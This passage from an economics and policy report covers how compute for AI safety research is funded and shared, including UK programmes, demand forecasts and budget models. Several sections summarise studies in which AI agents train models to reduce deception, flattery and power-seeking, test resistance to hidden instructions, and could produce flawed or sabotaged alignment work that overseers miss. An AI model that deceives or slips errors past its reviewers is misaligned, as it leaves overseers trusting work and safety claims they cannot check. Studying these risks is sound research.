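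Projects in other subjects differ just as widely in how much compute they use. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a language-model project that has used more than half a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, and an air-pollution model that took 384 GPU-hours (two days on eight GPUs). A count of 414 projects is therefore a poor guide to how the machine's time was divided.

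Applicants review up to five of one another's proposals. The organisers then sort the proposals into three tiers, prioritise the top tier, and use a partial lottery when there isn't enough computing time for every good proposal. This lottery could provide better evidence of the compute's effect than the user survey. Chance decides which proposals in the same draw get compute, so any later difference in output between winners and losers should be due to the compute.

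This would be a randomised experiment and, unlike the surveys discussed earlier, would not rely on researchers' own judgement. However, it would include few projects. If the average award were as large as the average start-up request, the whole call would fund about 24 projects, and the draw would decide only some of those. The government would probably have to combine several calls and follow the projects that lost the draw as carefully as those that won.

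### A demand forecast with doubtful units

The government also commissioned the consultancy Technopolis to forecast the country's demand for AI computing. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimates current demand at the equivalent of 33 to 40 billion hours a year on an Nvidia H100 GPU, and expects it to reach 1.1 trillion by 2031.

These numbers look far too large. Using 33 to 40 billion hours a year would take about 4 million H100s running continuously. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to a little over 15 million H100s, so the UK would be using about a quarter of the total, or somewhat less if the total has grown since that estimate. The forecast for 2031 would require about 126 million H100s.

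The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the size of the national machines. Technopolis estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of the country's current demand. That would be 5 or 6 billion hours a year, more than 100 times what Isambard-AI, the country's flagship AI supercomputer, could supply. A misprint of "billion" for "million" would not explain the discrepancy, because total demand would then be smaller than the output of Isambard-AI alone.

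Demand is projected to grow roughly 30-fold by 2031. This growth rate may be more useful than the totals, because an error in the units would cancel out if it affected both years equally. But the projection draws on a survey, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which asked people about their current use and expected growth. Technopolis warns that users of national facilities are probably over-represented. These users also have an interest in predicting rapid growth, because the government may use their answers to decide how many machines to buy.

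### Compute that comes with safety grants

The clearest example of public support for safety researchers' computing is the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The UK government announced the fund in July 2025, with more than £15 million, in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and the cloud company Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits.

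More funders joined later, including OpenAI with £5.6 million, and the total reached £27 million. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, invited 101 full proposals and announced 60 initial grants. About one application in 14 succeeded, compared with roughly one in five at NSF in the 2025 financial year. Many of the roughly 740 rejected applications may have been weak, but with 93% turned down, the fund is unlikely to have run out of good projects.

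The amount of computing per researcher varies. The AI Security Institute decides each project's credits based on its plans and circumstances. If the 60 projects shared the full £5 million equally, each would receive about £83,000. At the price DSIT put on AIRR time, that would buy roughly 27,000 GPU-hours, though commercial prices differ. This would be plenty for most interpretability or fine-tuning work, while a theorist might not need any computing.

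This flexibility suits the variety of safety research better than a fixed allowance. A team that has enough GPUs can ask for an engineer's salary instead, which the Georgetown survey suggests is often more useful. Credits also don't add users to a shared queue, and the project may offer API credits, which help people who study closed models. The main drawback is that credits run out, whereas a cluster keeps supplying computing time as long as someone funds and runs it.

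The first round of the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s Alignment Project funded more than 60 projects, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the programme's web page. The programme is now closed to applications, and AISI considers a similar one unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who built a team around one of these awards may have to find other funding when it ends.

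Among charitable programmes, the Center for AI Safety shares out time on its own cluster, while training programmes such as MATS and Anthropic's fellowship give newcomers a computing budget and a mentor. The number of mentors therefore limits how many people the training programmes can help, however cheap GPUs become.

### Do general programmes neglect safety?

The six priorities of the UK's open call are AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. AI safety is not on the list, but a safety researcher could still apply. The first priority includes new algorithms and software tools, so a method for examining the inside of a model might qualify. However, the reviewers are other applicants, many of whom will work on fusion or medicine, and they must score each proposal partly on its fit with the priorities.

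DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises AISI dedicated computing time for testing models, attacking their safeguards and studying the risks of the most advanced systems. AISI can decide how to allocate the time. The roadmap does not specify a number of GPU-hours, and the trade association techUK said that more detail was needed. Even OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team, which named a percentage, was reportedly not kept, so a promise without one gives little assurance until somebody publishes the actual use.

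Computing time set aside for AISI also goes first to its own staff, who include more than 100 technical people. Academics and non-profits would benefit only if AISI chose to share it with them.

If the government set aside 1.5% of Isambard-AI for outside safety researchers, it would give them more computing power than the best-known cluster reserved for them, the Center for AI Safety's 80 GPUs. That cluster can supply about 700,000 GPU-hours a year, which is 1.5% of Isambard-AI's maximum, and Isambard-AI's chips are faster. At DSIT's price, that share of Isambard-AI would be worth about £2.2 million a year.

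General programmes can also help safety researchers even if they admit none. If some of the chemists who dominated the university cluster described at the beginning moved their work to a national machine, the remaining users would have shorter queues. Counts of safety projects would miss this benefit. It may also be temporary, since other users can take up the freed capacity. Technopolis found, for example, that arts and humanities publications that refer to AI had more than tripled in five years.

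### Does subsidised compute speed up capability research?

People who worry that AI is advancing too quickly have reason to object to some of these programmes, because public money may speed up the development that safety researchers are trying to keep pace with. The start-ups that applied to Sovereign AI include companies building frontier models, and the fund's stated purpose is to make Britain a maker of AI.

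The amounts are small compared with what the leading companies have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 to 2.5 million H100s in late 2025. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips that are broadly similar to H100s, or 0.2% to 0.5% of that. Even with the whole machine, start-ups could not train a model on the scale of the largest companies' models.

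The comparison is less reassuring for ideas than for models. A more efficient training method can come from a small experiment and then spread to companies with far more hardware. The same is true of safety methods, so the effect of a programme depends on which projects it supports. Some projects are hard to classify even after the fact. The half-million-hour project on Isambard-AI studies how much language models generalise from their training data and how much they memorise it. The answer would help people who need to know whether a test score reflects more than memorisation, but the university also presents the work as a foundation for countries that want to build their own models.

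Companies would also have done some of the subsidised work anyway, renting GPUs at their own expense. The open call reduces this problem by capping the subsidy. A small company can receive compute worth at most 70% of the cost of a feasibility study and 45% of the cost of developing a product. For a medium-sized company, the limits are 60% and 35%. The company must fund the rest. These limits save public money, but they are the same for safety and capability work, and a non-profit that tests models for danger may find its share harder to raise than a start-up with investors would.

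A funder who wants to support only safety research can choose projects individually, as the Alignment Project does. This requires expert reviewers, who are scarce, and it cannot completely remove the overlap between safety and commercial work. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably also makes them easier to sell, and the project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

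### Will the queues come back?

Free computing time attracts users, and in Gordon's model of a fishery, newcomers keep arriving until no gain is left. The AIRR's first years look a little like this, since it had enough capacity at first and then began to come under strain. The roadmap described Britain's older public systems as "routinely oversubscribed" and reported that some researchers limited their ambitions in response.

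However, the strain on the AIRR came from the government's decisions to open the machines to start-ups and then increase their allowance. It could have limited access more tightly and kept the allowance smaller. Review panels and usage quotas also prevent the unlimited entry that Gordon assumed, so the people who get access can still do a useful amount of work.

Limiting entry to a programme shifts some of the crowding from the machines to the application process. If each of the 800 first applications to the Alignment Project took one person a week, researchers spent about 17 working years on them, mostly on applications that failed. At £2,000 a week, that time would cost £1.6 million, about 6% of what the fund awarded. This cost is worth accepting for a fund of that size, but excessive for a programme offering each applicant a few hundred GPU-hours. ACCESS deals with this by approving small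 requests quickly.

Expanding a machine can also be worth the money even if a new queue forms. If a machine doubles in size and its users double in number, each person may wait as long as before, but twice as much research gets done. The expansion would have failed only if the new users' work were worth less than the machine time it took, and the length of the queue doesn't measure that.

Supply will have to keep growing just to prevent conditions from getting worse. According to the July 2025 roadmap, most of Britain's public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. In the year to November 2026, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's supercomputers, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. A fall in the rankings doesn't reduce the GPU-hours available to users, but it means they are further behind people with newer machines.

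The government plans a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR by 2030, from 21 to 420 AI exaflops, a measure of calculating speed. Technopolis expects demand to grow 30-fold by 2031, so queues for the AIRR as a whole could well get longer. Safety researchers could still end up with more compute. If their number kept growing by 26% a year, it would slightly more than triple in five years, and if their share of the AIRR stayed constant, each would have about six times as much compute as before. They would lose that gain if faster-growing groups of users took over most of their share, which is more likely while nobody has committed to a set allocation for safety.

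## How should money and machines be divided between people, AI agents and experiments?

A funder that can spend its money on either researchers' salaries or GPU rental should shift money between them until the last dollar spent on each adds the same amount of research. If σ is 1 in the production function described earlier, compute's share of the budget should equal its weight in that function.

Suppose compute's weight is 0.3, a researcher costs $200,000 a year, and the funder has $10 million. Output is highest when $7 million pays for 35 researchers and $3 million buys compute. Another $100,000 would then raise output by about 1% in either use. If the funder hires 45 people instead, only $1 million remains for compute. Output falls by 14% even though there are 29% more people, so each person produces a third less. An extra dollar of compute would then add nearly four times as much output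 as an extra dollar of salary.

Funders whose grantees use a free cluster can end up with the second plan without noticing, because funding ten more people then doesn't seem to require more compute.

Nobody knows the right weight for safety research. The earlier estimates were 0.67 for frontier companies and roughly 0.2 for science in the 1930s and 1940s, and neither fits safety work well. Moderate errors reduce output only a little. The table shows how much output a funder would lose, compared with the best division, if the true weight were 0.1 or 0.5.

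| Share spent on compute | Loss if the true weight is 0.1 | Loss if the true weight is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 40% |
| 30% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 31% | none |

A funder who considers the two weights equally likely should spend about 30%, their average. That is never the best choice in hindsight, but it avoids the large losses. If σ is below 1, the right share also depends on prices, and when compute becomes cheaper, the funder should buy more of it per researcher but spend a smaller share of the budget on it.

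Funders could learn more about the weight by letting grantees move money between salaries and compute. If most grantees move money into compute, compute's original share was too low. Like the Georgetown survey's budget question, this test is unreliable for groups with free machines. The answer applies to a whole portfolio of grants rather than to each grant, since a theorist may need no compute while a team that trains models from scratch may need to spend most of its budget on it.

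### Agents that need the same chips

AI agents that write code and run experiments can do some of a researcher's work, but they run on the same kinds of chips as the experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, total labour is the number of people plus the number of AI copies, which depends on the compute available to run them. The model treats this compute as separate from the compute for experiments, but a group with one set of GPUs has to split them between agents and experiments.

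If σ is 1 and labour and experiments have equal weights, a group with 20 people, 100 GPUs and no agents has an output of √(20 × 100), or 44.7. If one GPU can run one agent that does as much as a person, the best division is 40 GPUs for agents and 60 for experiments. The 20 people and 40 agents then supply 60 units of labour, which with 60 units of compute for experiments gives an output of 60.

| Work done by one agent | GPUs running agents | GPUs for experiments | Output |
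|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of a person's, or less | 0 | 100 | 44.7 |
| Half a person's | 30 | 70 | 49.5 |
| The same as a person's | 40 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Twice a person's | 45 | 55 | 77.8 |

In the third row, agents raise output by about a third, but they also worsen the shortage of chips. The value of one more GPU rises from 0.22 units to 0.50, because it can now replace a person, while the value of one more person falls from 1.1 units to 0.50. A funder who could run such agents should therefore shift money from hiring to chips, and a group that shares its GPUs should expect the other users to want more of them.

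The example assumes that agents can do everything a person can. Tadepalli instead models research as many tasks, only some of which AI can perform. With that paper's σ of 0.61, agents capable of half the tasks could raise research capacity to at most about six times what people would manage alone, even with unlimited chips, because people would still have to do the remaining tasks. If agents learn more tasks but the number of chips stays the same, each task gets less compute. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute between agents and experiments to future research.

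Many safety researchers rent their agents through an API, so the agents run on a company's chips rather than their group's own. The group then has to weigh agents against other uses of its budget in dollars instead of GPUs, and any experiments the agents propose still run on the local cluster.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The most relevant test of agents in safety research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to reduce one fault, such as deception, in a small open-weight model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, got a score and tried again. The agents could read each other's results. Across ten faults, the best methods reduced the target behaviour, and most of the gains held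 up in test conversations that the agents had not trained for.

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in API charges, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour. Ten teams of agents working for the full 48 hours would have cost about $9,600. Training the 1,601 methods would have taken at most about 800 GPU-hours, worth about £2,500 at the price the British government puts on its own machines, plus time for scoring. The API charges were therefore probably higher than the cost of training.

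The $4 figure excludes GPU costs, so it understates what a funder would pay. The agents in the earlier weak-to-strong study, whose training runs could be longer, cost about $22 an hour each, including compute. An hour of a human researcher's pay appears to buy 37 agent-hours at $4, but it buys only about seven at $22.

Agents also outperformed people, though the conditions were uneven. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to spend up to eight hours on each idea for a training method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people worked on, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the agents had far more compute. For each fault, they tried roughly 150 methods, which together used about 75 GPU-hours of training. Each human idea got only three training runs, and the researchers could not revise their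 ideas after seeing a result. The agents' best score will also be too high, because it was picked from about 150 noisy ones. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Once many agents are working on a problem, a funder who pays for more may mostly get repeated work, because agents tend to come up with similar ideas. On flattery, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own unflattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95% used one family of techniques. Wen and colleagues had found that giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and better final results. But when Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the results were no better.

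People still had to choose the tests. One team of agents could see its score on only one test of resistance to hidden instructions. The model it trained closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test. On two related tests the agents had not seen, the model closed 2% of the gap on one and got worse on the other. Good results required several tests that measured the same fault in different ways, and people had inspected examples and model answers from each test before using it. Wen and colleagues therefore expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and running experiments to designing evaluations. If they are right, money saved on routine experiments should pay for experts who can design and check tests.

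Some safety research has no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Even without sabotage, a developer could then be confident that a dangerous model was safe. Cheap agents make this worse if they produce work faster than anyone can check it.

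Agents have also done badly when they had to decide what to investigate. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities of language models and one on a method for tables of data. Each run had six days, $3,000 in API credits and a separate GPU budget. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers and would have rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

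The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty GPU environments and needed human help with only one software bug. But they made poor decisions about resources. Both runs ended with more than half of the API budget unspent, even though the agents could check the balance at any time and knew that their own reviewers were still rejecting the papers. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dismissed promising ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets, though they could have afforded better tests.

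A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the opposite way. The system spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different ideas, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it was time to write. Thrift alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that larger budgets would have helped, because the graders objected mainly to the choice of experiments rather than their number.

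This evidence comes from only two projects, the graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the team already doubted that AI would soon take over its own development. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 also kept the team from testing the company's strongest model. Still, the two studies are consistent. Agents can replace much of the labour of running experiments towards a measurable goal, but in mid-2026 they were poor substitutes for the person who decides which experiments are worth the money. For open-ended work, a funder would do better to release compute in stages, with a researcher checking a small pilot before agents use the rest.

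### Ways to share a scarce machine

Once a group has its machines, somebody must decide who uses them. Each common rule favours a different kind of user.

| Rule | Newcomers | Large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Need a grant or credits | Possible for anyone who can pay |
| Queue | Wait like everyone else | Usually wait longest |
| Peer review | Suffer from a short record | Possible if reviewers agree |
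| Lottery | Have the same chance as others | Possible, but hard to plan |
| Equal small grants | Do best | Impossible unless groups pool their grants |
| A few large grants | Mostly get nothing | Do best |

A price discourages waste and makes people who want GPUs in the busiest week pay for the delay they cause. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (posted in 2025) proposes a clock auction, in which prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply. Starting prices are higher for busy machines, to push users towards idle ones. The paper reports advantages over traditional methods, though it calls its results preliminary. The drawback for research is that a rich group can outbid a poorer one that has a better question.

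An organiser can avoid this by rationing requests instead of charging money. *Non-Monetary Mechanisms for Stochastic Scheduling via Sampled Pairwise Externality Compensation* (2026) models competing labs that share a cluster and need it at unpredictable times. Each lab chooses when to request the cluster, up to its fair share, so it has a reason to save requests for its most important jobs. The organiser doesn't need to know how many jobs a lab has or what they are worth, and a lab still benefits even if the others behave badly. This result is theoretical, and researchers might find the rules harder to follow than a queue.

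Queues need the least administration, but they put large jobs at a disadvantage. At the Center for AI Safety, staff can lift the time limit or move a job up the queue case by case. This lets some large experiments run, but it favours people who know they can ask.

Agents will strain queues that ration by user. The 150 people on the university cluster described at the beginning submitted about 49 jobs each in ten days. One of Anthropic's five-agent teams tried about 150 methods in two days. At that rate, with one job per method, it would submit about 750 jobs in ten days, as many as 15 of the cluster's users. Long queues also won't discourage agents as they do people, because an agent loses nothing by waiting overnight. Limits on GPU-hours per group would work better than limits on the number of people.

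Peer review can direct machines to the most valuable projects if experts can tell which those are, but the evidence from conferences is discouraging. Kirgis and colleagues recount that NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Proposals are probably harder to judge than finished papers. Reviewers also tend to rely on track records. The Center for AI Safety considers a team's previous output on the cluster when it decides on an extension, which is sensible but gives existing users an advantage over newcomers.

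If reviewers can recognise poor proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, choosing among the good ones by lottery loses little and gives newcomers a fair chance. Britain's open call uses such a partial lottery. A lottery without any review would be riskier, especially now that agents can write proposals at almost no cost. The organiser would at least have to limit entries per person.

The size of grants matters as much as how recipients are chosen. With a compute weight of 0.3, doubling a group's compute raises its output by only 23%, so taking all the compute from one group to double another's is usually wasteful. Small grants are better unless an experiment needs a minimum amount of compute to work at all. Suppose a programme has 100,000 A100 GPU-hours and 100 applicants. Equal grants of 1,000 hours would be generous for most interpretability projects, but nobody could repeat the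 largest data-poisoning run, which took about 45,000. The programme could instead allocate 90,000 hours to two runs of that size and give all 100 applicants 100 hours each, enough for a project like the tool-use study.

A mixture like this seems better than either extreme, particularly if the winners of large grants have to publish the models they train, so that other groups can study them with small grants. But there is little evidence for any of these rules in safety research. *FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, a survey and a simulation to study how Britain shares its research computing in general. A safety programme could learn more by trying two rules side by side and comparing what users produced under each.

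### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

Some donors doubt that safety experiments are worth their cost. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, an experiment that uses $50,000 of compute has to do as much good as saving ten lives, and a researcher paid $200,000 has to do as much good as saving 40. This reasoning applies equally to compute and salaries, so it is an argument against funding the research as a whole. People who think that safety work might prevent a catastrophe will reject it in both cases.

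This is an argument against compute in particular only if compute adds less per dollar than salaries do. In the $10 million example, each researcher has about $86,000 worth of compute a year. Moving $1 million from compute to a health charity would lower research output by 11%, while taking it from salaries and compute in proportion to their shares of the budget would lower output by 10%. A donor who wants to give more to health should therefore cut both.

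Spending on compute can get less scrutiny than hiring. An employer may take months to decide whether to hire somebody, but a researcher can spend a year's salary on GPUs in a few days without anyone checking the plan. The system that used up $3,000 in two days is a small example. The remedy is to review expensive experiments more closely, which is worthwhile for a $50,000 experiment but not for a $500 one.

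Critics also point out that AI companies already run many experiments. Outside money adds little if it repeats them, but companies don't publish everything and have less reason than outsiders to look for results that would embarrass them. A more fundamental criticism is that experiments on today's models can't solve the problems that much more capable systems will pose. A funder who believes this should put compute's weight near zero and fund theorists, while one who is unsure can treat that doubt like the uncertainty in the first table and reduce compute's share without eliminating it.

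### Do subsidies only raise prices?

Chip factories take years to build, so the world's supply of AI chips is nearly fixed in the short run. A subsidy to every buyer would mostly raise the price, because buyers would be bidding for the same chips with more money. Critics of computing subsidies sometimes make the same argument against subsidizing safety researchers.

It is much weaker when the subsidy goes to a small group. If funders rented another 10,000 H100s for safety work, a very large increase for the field, other customers would have to give up less than 0.1% of the 15 million that Epoch AI estimated to exist. If a 1% rise in price makes those customers use 0.5% less, the price would need to rise by only about 0.13%. Safety researchers would therefore receive almost everything the subsidy paid for, as intended. There would still be some loss to society, because the customers who valued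 the chips least would give them up.

The objection is correct when the people receiving the subsidy are the only bidders. If a cluster sells its time for credits and the organiser gives every group 50% more credits, prices rise by 50% and everyone gets the same GPU-hours as before. Extra money helps groups on a full cluster only if they can spend it on other machines.

Spending on some salaries is more likely than spending on chips to take resources from other safety research. Experienced mentors are scarce, so a grant to hire one may only raise pay and move the person from one safety group to another. Renting a GPU almost certainly takes it from a customer who isn't doing safety research.
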